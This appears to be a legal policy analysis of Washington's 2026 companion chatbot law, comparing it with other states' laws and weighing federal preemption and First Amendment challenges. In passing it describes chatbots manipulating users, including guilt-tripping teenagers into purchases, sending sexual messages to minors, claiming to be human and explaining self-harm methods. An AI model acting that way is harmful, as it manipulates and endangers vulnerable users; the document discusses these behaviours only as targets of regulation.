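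The Reason Foundation suggested an affirmative defense for operators of every size. An operator that broke the law could escape liability by proving that it took reasonable steps to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to adopt protocols for preventing it from claiming to be human and for referring suicidal users to crisis services. The defense wouldn't have covered the rules on sexual content and manipulation.

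It would have helped with honest mistakes. If a software update disabled the notices for one night, the developer could have pointed to the previously working system and the repair it made in the morning. Under the current law, the missing notices are violations however careful the developer was.

But the draft had a serious flaw. Its defense would have applied to the rule against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, while requiring only a protocol for referrals. A company could have shown a suicidal user a crisis line number, let the chatbot explain a method in the next message, and still claimed the defense. OpenAI has already cited ChatGPT's referrals in its defense against the Raine family's suit. The draft also asked operators only to take reasonable steps to "adopt" a crisis protocol, although the group's explanation said they should have to maintain and implement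 it.

A right to cure, which gives developers a short period to fix mistakes, would suit small developers better if it covered only the notices and the published information. Sundberg reports that advocates see cure periods as a way for companies to avoid accountability, and that these periods raise the attorney general's costs. Those objections are strong when the violation is a manipulative conversation with a child, because it can't be undone, but much weaker when a developer has forgotten to post a protocol and can do so the same day.

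## How Washington's law compares with those of other states

Washington's legislators had a California law, SB 243, to work from. It passed on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026, two weeks before the first hearing in Olympia. It required operators to disclose that a chatbot wasn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and barred them from offering one without a protocol for suicidal users. For users they knew were minors, operators also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

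The bill Ferguson requested followed this outline, and in February Washington's legislators replaced its original definition of a companion chatbot with one very close to SB 243's. The main difference is that a California companion chatbot must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a phrase Washington left out. The maker of an assistant that remembers years of tax questions but answers like an accountant could therefore argue in California that its product doesn't meet social needs and so falls outside the definition, an argument it lacks in Washington. The difference probably matters less for the big general assistants, since Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's definition to cover some of them too.

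Washington's law requires much more of operators than California's SB 243 does. It extends the notices to every user, makes them hourly for minors and adds the list of banned manipulative techniques. But it offers less to people who sue, because it guarantees no minimum damages. A Californian can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

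### Five laws side by side

Oregon enacted SB 1546 in March 2026, the same month as Washington's law. Colorado and Connecticut followed in May. California and New York, which already had chatbot laws, passed stricter ones in the fall.

The table uses the statutes in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). For Colorado, it uses the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), except for the penalty, which comes from the introduced bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026). The California column shows the rules that apply from July 1, 2027, when most of SB 1119 takes effect.

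| | Washington | Oregon | Colorado | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Human-like responses; can sustain a relationship | Simulates a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Public AI services that mainly simulate human conversation | Human-like responses; can meet social needs | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses |
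| Minors' rules apply when | Operator knows, or chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Operator knows | Age check shows a child, or operator skips the check | Operator hasn't properly established that the user is an adult |
| Age checks | None | None | Commercially reasonable or generally accepted estimate | Check ages or protect everyone as a child | Required before offering restricted features |
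| Notices | Everyone: at the start and every three hours; minors: hourly | Minors: every three hours; others: only if they might be misled | Repeated for all users | Children: periodic; others: only if they might be misled | None added; earlier state law still applies |
| Crisis duties | Detect, refer, prevent harmful content | Same, plus further help if the user persists | Refer; escalate repeated or severe cases | Refer; for a child in imminent danger, alert a linked parent or connect to a helpline | Bars content promoting self-harm to minors; earlier state law still applies |
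| Who may sue, and for how much | Attorney general: up to $7,500 per violation; people with financial losses: actual damages, sometimes increased | Injured users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Attorney general: $1,000 per violation in the introduced bill | Prosecutors: up to $5,000 or $15,000 per child per violation; harmed children: actual damages | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |

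Oregon kept the kind of three-part definition that Washington dropped, including the loophole Jon Pincus found in it. A chatbot that avoids asking questions may therefore fall outside Oregon's law but not Washington's.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) takes a different approach. As Tobey and colleagues explain, it forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Suppose a company tests its filter and finds that one sexual message in a thousand gets through. The test helps show that the company took reasonable measures under Washington's law, but the result could show that the harm was foreseeable under Connecticut's. International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) reported that legal experts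 called the Connecticut law the most restrictive of its kind in the country, but that was before California and New York acted again.

### Where Washington is stricter

Tobey and colleagues wrote in September that Washington's law goes furthest on chatbots that claim to be human, because operators must try to prevent such claims to any user. Several other states require this only for minors. Oregon has no equivalent protection for an adult who asks a role-play character whether it is human, though the operator must still post a notice if a reasonable person would be fooled. New York's new law also protects adults, but only until the operator confirms that they are adults.

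Washington's law also requires the most frequent notices of the three West Coast laws that Mayer Brown compared. The 15-year-old who chats from 6:00 to 10:30 p.m. gets five notices in Washington. Oregon requires a disclosure and a reminder every three hours, so two notices could be enough for the same chat, although the reminder must also suggest a break.

More notices may not protect a child better, because the evidence that they change behavior is weak. California's new default settings would end a child's session after an hour and limit use to two hours a day. Only a parent could change those limits.

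Washington's law is weaker on claims of consciousness, which it doesn't generally ban. Oregon bars chatbots from telling minors that they are sentient, and SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from telling a child that they are sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

California's SB 1119 lists fourteen chatbot behaviors that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. The item on purchases needed to maintain the relationship matches Washington's almost word for word, so California may have borrowed from Washington this time, or both states may have used the same earlier draft. The item on discouraging breaks is also very similar but omits Washington's word "designed", so a plaintiff in California has less need to prove what the company intended.

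### What the Spokane family could claim elsewhere

Differences in enforcement can matter more than differences in wording. Under Washington's law, the Spokane mother could probably claim only for her $180 in gifts and subscription fees, not for her son's $8,000 treatment.

In Oregon, people can sue if they suffer "loss or injury", according to the *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026). That is broader than Washington's requirement of injury to business or property. If a court counted a chatbot's ten guilt-tripping replies as ten violations, a family in Oregon could claim $10,000 even if it had never paid for the app. The company would presumably argue that the replies were a single violation, worth $1,000.

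California's new law almost reverses Washington's result. A family that alleges only financial harm must have lost more than $1,000, so $180 wouldn't be enough. But a child can sue for serious emotional distress, and the son's depression might qualify. If so, the treatment bill would be part of the family's actual damages.

New York's new law gives families no right to sue. The state's attorney general can seek restitution and damages, and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Washington's maximum penalty is smaller, and its attorney general has no explicit power to seek such an order, but a Washington family with a financial loss can sue without waiting for the state to act.

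### Age checks

Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared apply their rules for minors when a company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Only Colorado and Georgia required companies to estimate it, and Georgia limited that duty based on the risk of sexually explicit content. California and New York have since gone further.

California relies partly on the Digital Age Assurance Act, which requires operating systems to collect a user's age at setup and send apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer who receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. For users who arrive through a web browser, California will apply the standard in its social media law, and the proposed regulations for that law would not let companies rely on users to state their own age.

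Other states' age checks may trigger Washington's rules for minors more often, although Washington requires no checks itself. A national operator that uses the same age signal everywhere will have a hard time claiming not to know that the ninth grader with a false birth date is a minor. The signal would still be wrong in every app, however, if someone entered a false age when setting up the phone.

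In New York, an operator must use an approved method to establish that a user is an adult before offering them restricted features. Until detailed regulations apply, it can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must also offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

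### How far New York goes

New York prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery (possibly even "Great question!"), personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user. A chatbot also can't use personal information that the minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, so asking about a chemistry exam the minor mentioned in an earlier session could break that rule.

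The law has no general defense for companies that took reasonable measures. A company could still argue that a single flattering sentence is a mistake and not a "design feature", because the law defines unsafe features as features that generate such outputs. But few companies will want to rely on that argument when penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's bill the country's strongest AI safety bill for children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum was more cautious, telling LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. This uncertainty is a serious problem because a chatbot tutor should be able to remember last week's lesson and tell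 a student that an essay is good, both of which Washington's narrower list of prohibited behaviors allows.

Gluck expects that other states may copy California's or New York's law when their legislatures meet in 2027. Pincus worried that Washington's law would become the template, but legislators can now choose these newer, stronger laws instead.

### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general is writing rules to explain the state's statute, a step Washington's law doesn't provide for. The draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) defines a continuous interaction as one that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity". Such an interaction can also span several conversations or chatbot characters. Under this definition, a company couldn't restart the timer for notices whenever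 a teenager took a break for dinner or switched characters. Washington leaves it to the courts to decide whether a break or a change of character restarts the timer.

The draft also defines the "evidence-based method" that Colorado's law mentions for measuring suicidal thoughts as one whose reliability and accuracy researchers have tested, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The draft's examples are mostly clinical screening tools, not programs that scan chat messages, so a company would have to get its chatbot to ask suitable questions or prove that its classifier works. That would be expensive for a small developer, but Washington's "reasonable methods" standard gives parents no comparable assurance.

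Colorado will also collect annual reports from July 1, 2027 and publish them. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects the state to do this within its existing budget (*HB 26-1263*, 2026). Washington could probably have collected its operators' referral counts just as cheaply, instead of leaving parents and researchers to find them on each company's website. The Colorado Attorney General invited comments on draft rules until at least October 26, and the rules would take effect on January 1 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

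### Google and the bills in other states

In a September 2026 investigation republished by OPB, NPR reported that Google was drafting AI chatbot laws around the country. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had described a similar pattern in March, with bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled Oregon's but were easier on companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, and critics feared this exemption could cover popular products from companies such as Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits and narrowed when the rules for minors applied.

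Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on March 18. Google didn't respond to Transformer's questions about its role. The shared wording suggests coordination but doesn't show who wrote each bill. States also copy each other openly, as Washington did with California. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

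Washington wasn't one of the six states, and the most serious criticism doesn't apply to its law. The law exempts four kinds of product, but not chatbots built into other services, so it covers an assistant inside a social network if the assistant meets the general definition and no exemption applies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) was meant to limit that state's exemption by excluding social media features and products designed to simulate companionship from it.

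The criticism about lawsuits applies only in part, since Washington allows private suits but only over financial losses.

The criticism about minors applies much more directly to Washington's law. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, who supported Washington's bill in January, told Transformer that the narrow triggers in the six bills were a "technical loophole", because a company might avoid the rules even when it knows a user is probably a child. Washington's use of "knows" may leave the same loophole for general assistants. Oregon's "reason to believe" would have been better.

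### What companies must do on January 1, 2027

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws when Tobey and colleagues counted them on September 1. California and New York have since each added a second law, bringing the total to fourteen laws in twelve states. Other counts differ because they include different kinds of law. KQ2 counted 15 states in July, including Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Tobey and colleagues classified Maine's and Utah's laws separately, as mental health chatbot laws.

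The Washington, Oregon and Colorado laws start to apply on January 1, 2027, as do New York's new law and part of California's. Laws in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island also take effect that year.

A national operator can meet many of the January requirements with one version of its product:

- Tell every user at the start that the chatbot is AI, repeat this hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, and include a suggestion to take a break for minors.
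- Prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.
- Detect suicidal or self-harming users, give them a link to 988, and offer further help if they continue to express such thoughts.
- Publish the crisis protocol on the website and in the app, and keep a count of referrals.

Age requirements are much harder to meet with one version of an app. The operator needs a reasonable way to estimate ages in Colorado and a stricter check in New York. Until the stricter check is ready, it must give New Yorkers the restricted version, including adults whose age it hasn't confirmed. A companion app that can't remember past conversations or express affection lacks most of what its users want, so some companies will probably exclude minors instead, though they will still have to check ages to do so.

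California's SB 1119 repeals SB 243's protections for known minors on January 1, but most of their replacements don't start until July 1. The duty to check users' ages or treat everyone as a child is not delayed. Because the protections that a company would have to give everyone are delayed, the law, read literally, would let a company choose to treat everyone as a child for six months without changing anything.

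This looks like a drafting mistake, and companies that already protect minors have little reason to stop. But during the first half of 2027, Washington's law will entitle a 15-year-old whose age the company knows to hourly notices and reasonable measures against sexual messages, while California's companion chatbot laws will guarantee neither.

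## Whether federal law or the First Amendment could block it

No federal statute clearly overrides Washington's law, and as of early December 2026 there is no known lawsuit against it or any other state's companion chatbot law. Congress could still preempt, or displace, state AI laws, but it discussed doing so for much of 2026 without finishing a bill. A court could also find that parts of the law violate the First Amendment, which is a more immediate problem, particularly for the rules on what a chatbot can write to minors.

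### The president's order

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws under the Supremacy Clause. The clause doesn't list executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. An agency can displace state law only by using power that Congress gave it.

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs federal officials to look for ways to challenge or discourage state AI laws, but it doesn't claim to cancel any of them. Under its last section, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. A company that breaks Washington's law therefore can't defend itself by citing the order.

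The order told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force still has to convince a judge that a law is invalid. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Neither argument fits Washington's law well. The law treats in-state and out-of-state companies the same, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. The federal government also has no detailed regulations on companion chatbots that the law could conflict with.

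The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission may not have that power. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned the commission's attempt to preempt two states' limits on city-run broadband networks. Another part of the order concerns state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs". That description poorly fits a rule against a chatbot claiming to be human, since the claim is false.

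The order also puts a more practical, financial pressure on states. It requires the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and makes states with such laws ineligible for part of their remaining federal broadband money. Agencies must also consider whether they can make other grants conditional on states promising not to enforce such laws. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. If Washington State promised not to enforce its law, the promise would restrain the attorney general but wouldn't obviously stop a parent from suing.

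The order's exemption for child safety covers only the proposal for a federal law that two of the president's advisers had to write. They may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state child safety rules, but nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over such a rule or the Commerce Department from calling it onerous. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, therefore overstates the exemption when it writes that the order "explicitly exempts child safety measures from its preemption framework". Washington's law also protects adults, through its notices every three hours and its suicide protocol, so part of it may fall outside the exemption.

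The exemption probably helped laws like Washington's politically. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says it opened the way for both Republican and Democratic states to regulate companion chatbots. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing the AI laws Trump had warned them against.

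An older federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, might help companies more. It generally protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. A role-play platform could argue that its users write the characters, but its model writes the replies, which are hard to describe as somebody else's content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that the statute doesn't protect AI-generated text, though his remark wasn't a ruling.

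### The proposals in Congress

The White House's own framework for legislation, published in March 2026, asked Congress not to preempt states' "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. This exemption is narrower than the one in the order because it leaves out laws that, like Washington's, apply specifically to AI. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend concluded that legislation based on the framework would preempt California's and New York's requirements for periodic reminders that a chatbot isn't a person. It would presumably preempt Washington's requirement for hourly notices too.

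Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much narrower proposal, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that states could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed, including how companies offer AI products to the public. Product liability claims would also survive.

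Washington's law would almost certainly survive this draft, because its duties fall on whoever makes a chatbot available. Legislators strengthened that position in February by removing the word "develops" from the definition of an operator. The law also lets operators use filters or instructions instead of retraining a model. That undercuts an argument a company might make, that the law regulates development because only retraining can stop its chatbot from guilt-tripping teenagers. AI safety groups told Roll Call that they opposed the preemption, partly because they expected it to reach further than its wording suggested. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the proposal is only a discussion draft, which its sponsors published for comment before introducing it.

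At the same time, the White House was negotiating for broader preemption. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 10 that under the proposed deal, Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and also pass the Kids Online Safety Act, protections against unauthorized AI copies of people, and age verification. Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading the work on the text. If the final text blocked every state AI law, it would block Washington's. If it kept the order's exemption for child safety, the rules for minors would probably survive, but the notices for adults might not. Later that month, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to preempt "some" state AI laws, which leaves open whether Washington's law would be affected.

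The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act is the only one of these proposals to pass a chamber. The House approved it 267 to 117 on June 29. Its chatbot section partly overlaps with Washington's law. Chatbots would have to tell minors that they aren't real people at the start of a session and whenever asked, provide crisis hotline details, and suggest a break after three hours. They also couldn't claim to be licensed professionals.

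The March version of the federal bill would have preempted state laws on similar subjects, but the version that passed the House leaves more protective state laws in place (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). Washington's hourly notices and its ban on manipulative techniques are more protective. But Washington doesn't require a suggested break, as the federal bill does, so a court might have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or rule by rule. Either way, an operator could obey both. According to *Kids safety package wins House approval*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's prospects in the Senate were poor, partly because the two chambers disagreed about whether to block state AI laws.

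In September, three senators were negotiating a different bill. It would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the federal government block unsafe releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws, but the senators hadn't published any text. Senator Ted Cruz described its subject as biological and nuclear threats. An override limited to those threats wouldn't affect Washington State's companion chatbot law, but one covering all state AI laws would.

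Congress has enacted none of these proposals. WLF (2026), from a pro-business legal foundation, argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise whatever the president ordered. That still seems right, and members of both parties would find child safety the hardest part of state AI law to vote to override.

### Which rulings count in Washington

A company or trade group could challenge the law on free speech grounds by suing the attorney general and asking a federal judge to block it. An operator could also wait until it is sued and raise the First Amendment as a defense. Waiting too long could weaken a company's request for an emergency order, since judges often take delay as a sign that the harm isn't urgent.

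US Supreme Court rulings bind every court in Washington. The state is in the Ninth Circuit, so rulings from that circuit's appeals court bind federal trial judges in Washington. State judges may find those rulings persuasive but don't have to follow them. Rulings from other regions are only persuasive.

| Ruling | Result | Binding in Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) | Struck down limits on selling violent video games to minors | Yes |
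| Supreme Court, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) | Upheld age checks on pornography sites | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) | Allowed a required notice about radiation from phones | In federal courts |
| Ninth Circuit, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Found that required reports on content moderation probably violated the First Amendment | In federal courts |
| Ninth Circuit, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) | Left most limits on "addictive feeds" for minors in place, but blocked one about "likes" | In federal courts |
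| Sixth Circuit, Ohio case (2026) | Revived a parental consent rule for social media | No |
| Colorado federal trial court (2025) | Blocked warnings to minors on social media | No |
| Virginia federal trial court (2026) | Blocked daily time limits for minors on social media | No |
| Florida federal trial court, Setzer case (2025) | Refused to treat chatbot output as protected speech at an early stage | No |

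The Florida ruling is the only one on the list about a chatbot. Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's replies. In May 2025, Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't adequately explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

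Washington shouldn't depend much on this ruling. Nobody at Character.AI chooses a chatbot's individual sentences the way a person decides what a newspaper prints, which supports Conway's doubt that the replies are speech. But the company chooses its model's training and instructions, and users read the replies much as they read a novel. A judge who accepted either of these points would have to apply the First Amendment to the law's restrictions. The required notices raise a free speech question whether or not the chatbot's replies are speech, because the state is making the company itself say something.

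### The notices

The result would depend heavily on which test the court used. Under the lenient *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. The disclosure requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and can't be unduly burdensome. Under strict scrutiny, which most laws fail, the state has to prove that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work.

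Recent rulings on social media warnings have gone against the states. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) blocked a state law requiring platforms to warn minors about the health effects of social media. Goldman (2025) explains in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* that the court rejected the lenient test and found that the law failed strict scrutiny.

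California and 17 other states or territories supported Colorado's appeal, calling the warnings "fact-based notices", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups replied in a brief that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", as MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reports. Colorado dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), so the block remains in place and the appeals court won't rule on the dispute.

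A similar Minnesota law, which requires warning labels on social media, was on hold on July 1 while a challenge went ahead (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). Minnesota argues that its label requirement regulates commercial speech, which gets weaker First Amendment protection (MLex, *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings*, 2026). On November 13, NetChoice, the trade association behind these cases, then sued New York over its warnings (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

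Washington's notice is much easier to defend than these warnings because nobody disputes that a chatbot isn't human, while scientists disagree about how social media affects teenagers' health. The Ninth Circuit has also applied the lenient test to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing false advertising. In the Berkeley case, it let the city require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal exposure guidelines.

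The Colorado judge's other reason is more of a problem for Washington. According to AEI's *Compelling platforms to convey state-sponsored speech*, the judge found that the warnings weren't commercial speech because they weren't advertisements and didn't propose a transaction. A notice in the middle of a role-play isn't an advertisement either. Washington could answer that the notice works like a product label, telling customers what the product is while they use it. The comparison seems fair, but the Ninth Circuit hasn't ruled on a notice like this one.

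The hourly repetition is also harder to justify than the message. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning for soda advertisements because it found that requiring the warning to fill at least 20% of the advertisement was unduly burdensome. Washington lets operators choose a short notice, so the burden should be small. Still, a company could cite the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a nearly identical banner had no detectable effect on adults. That result might not matter under the lenient test, because telling people the truth about a product is a legitimate purpose in itself, but it would seriously weaken the state's case under strict scrutiny.

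Of the law's restrictions on output, the rule against claiming to be human is probably the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because states can punish businesses that deceive customers about what they sell. The rule is harder to defend when applied to fiction, such as a chatbot playing Marcus the firefighter and describing his childhood, but a judge who wanted to uphold it could read "claiming to be human" as covering only sincere answers.

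### The limits on what a chatbot writes to minors

These limits are more vulnerable because they depend on what the chatbot says. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules, even when a state wants to protect children.

Washington's case is strongest on sexually explicit content. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has let states keep minors from getting material that is obscene for them, and in 2025 it upheld Texas's age checks for such material under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. But "suggestive dialogue" includes much more than obscenity, and the First Amendment generally protects writing like the 17-year-old's flirtatious scene for drama class.

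*Brown* is the precedent that most threatens Washington's restrictions on manipulative techniques. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, citing studies that linked such games to aggression. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed correlation, not causation, and struck the law down. The evidence on companion chatbots has the same weakness, since neither the chat logs nor the experiments on goodbyes show that manipulative replies harm children.

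Washington could argue that *Brown* was about stories and ideas, while this law regulates how a product interacts with its customers. "Buy me the ring, or I don't think we'll last" is a sales pitch, and courts allow much more regulation of sales pitches, especially deceptive ones aimed at children. A notification that urges a lonely teenager to come back is arguably closer to marketing than to literature. The argument is much weaker for praise and romance, because a chatbot can praise a student's essay or play a love interest without selling anything. A company would say that the state is restricting such speech because it disapproves of the content.

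The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling on California's social media law supports distinguishing design features from content. It left in place most limits on feeds that use minors' past behavior to choose what they see next. But it blocked a requirement to hide a post's "like" count by default, because that rule depended on the content of the information. A court could similarly treat reminders to return as a design feature and "excessive praise" as content.

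Companies would also argue that the limits are too vague, as the Reason Foundation did in February. In court, this would be a due process objection under the Fourteenth Amendment. Judges expect particular clarity from laws that restrict speech, because people who can't tell what a law prohibits tend to avoid speech that it allows. "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents" is fairly clear, but "excessive praise" and "suggestive dialogue" are much less so.

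Federal courts reached different results in 2026 on state laws restricting minors' access to social media. On February 27, a court blocked Virginia's daily time limits. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a pattern in which courts accept the goal of protecting children but restrict the means. Washington's law is easier to defend because it doesn't limit how long minors can chat. In June, the Sixth Circuit revived Ohio's parental consent rule for children under 16. It held that the trade group NetChoice wasn't the right party to argue for children's rights and hadn't shown that the law was too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). If judges in Washington agreed, a trade group would have to rely on its members' own rights, or a teenager would have to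 join the suit.

Washington would also benefit from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Under that decision, a challenger who wants a court to strike down a rule completely must show that, across all the situations the rule covers, its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A challenger to Washington's rule would therefore have to address the chatbots that kept sending sexual messages to a 13-year-old as well as the drama student.

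The Supreme Court's general attitude is less encouraging for the state. In its complaint against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) quotes the Court's statement in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that no official "may command our tongues or silence our voices". That statement is useful to chatbot companies because the case concerned Colorado's attempt to protect minors from words in a private conversation, specifically a therapist's attempts to change their sexual orientation.

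### The self-harm protocol

Detecting suicidal users isn't speech, so the First Amendment has little to do with that part of the protocol. Referring them to a suicide hotline is compelled speech, and a company could cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against California's requirement that pregnancy centers post a notice about state-funded abortions and other services. The Court didn't apply its more lenient test for some required disclosures, partly because the notice described services that somebody else provided, as a hotline referral also does.

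But a suicide hotline isn't controversial the way abortion is, and in the same decision the Court said it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible. The referral also appears only when a user seems to be in danger, and the operator can add whatever it likes. Even under strict scrutiny the state would have a good argument, because few purposes are more compelling than preventing suicide and it's hard to think of a milder rule. The company's best reply would be that nobody has shown that chatbot referrals prevent suicides.

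The ban on content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it applies to adults and has no exception for fiction or research. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court considered a similar problem in the case of a man who had urged people online to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of a criminal statute that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted only of words. The ruling doesn't bind Washington courts, but if one followed it, the rule against encouragement would be likely to be struck down, while the rule against instructions might survive in conversations with a suicidal user.

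A court would have good reasons to reach a different result on Washington's law. It requires a company to take reasonable measures with a product, whereas the Minnesota statute punished a person for speaking. A chatbot also has no opinions about suicide to express. Both points depend on the unsettled question from the Setzer case, but a judge may be more willing to accept them when the output is a method of suicide than when it is a compliment.

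Operators must also publish their protocol and referral count. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected to making social media companies explain how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and similar subjects, because the answers would reveal opinions on controversial questions. In another 2024 case, it objected to making companies report how their products might expose children to harmful content. Washington's referral count is only a number, but the description of the safeguards is closer to what the court rejected, particularly if the attorney general demanded an explanation of what the company considers harmful. A factual account of the classifier and the hotline banner should be safe.

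### What would survive a partial defeat

The law has a severability clause, under which the rest of the law stays in force if a court finds one provision invalid. The clause also covers particular uses of a provision, so a judge could bar the state from applying the rule on self-harm content to a novelist but not to a chatbot that coaches a suicidal user.

If a court struck down "suggestive dialogue", operators would still have to guard against sexually explicit content. If it removed excessive praise and romance from the list of manipulative techniques, the other six examples would remain. The rules for minors have their own notice requirement and their own ban on claiming to be human, so a ruling that adults don't need notices wouldn't automatically end them for children.

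Courts divide laws this way. In June 2026, a federal judge in Nebraska blocked one section of the state's Parental Rights in Social Media Act and left the rest alone, in *Memorandum and Order* (2026). The Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on "likes" but not its limits on feeds.

A severability clause is strong evidence that legislators wanted the rest of a law to survive if a court struck down part of it, but it can't preserve rules that no longer make sense without the missing part. If a court found the definition of a companion chatbot too vague, for example, none of the law's duties would have a defined product to apply to. If it struck down the section that connects the law to the Consumer Protection Act, the duties would remain, but there would be no clear way to enforce them.

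Companies that successfully sue the attorney general might still face lawsuits from families, because the court's order would normally restrain the attorney general and not private plaintiffs. The mother in Spokane could sue over her $60 in virtual gifts, and the operator would have to make its First Amendment argument again in her case.
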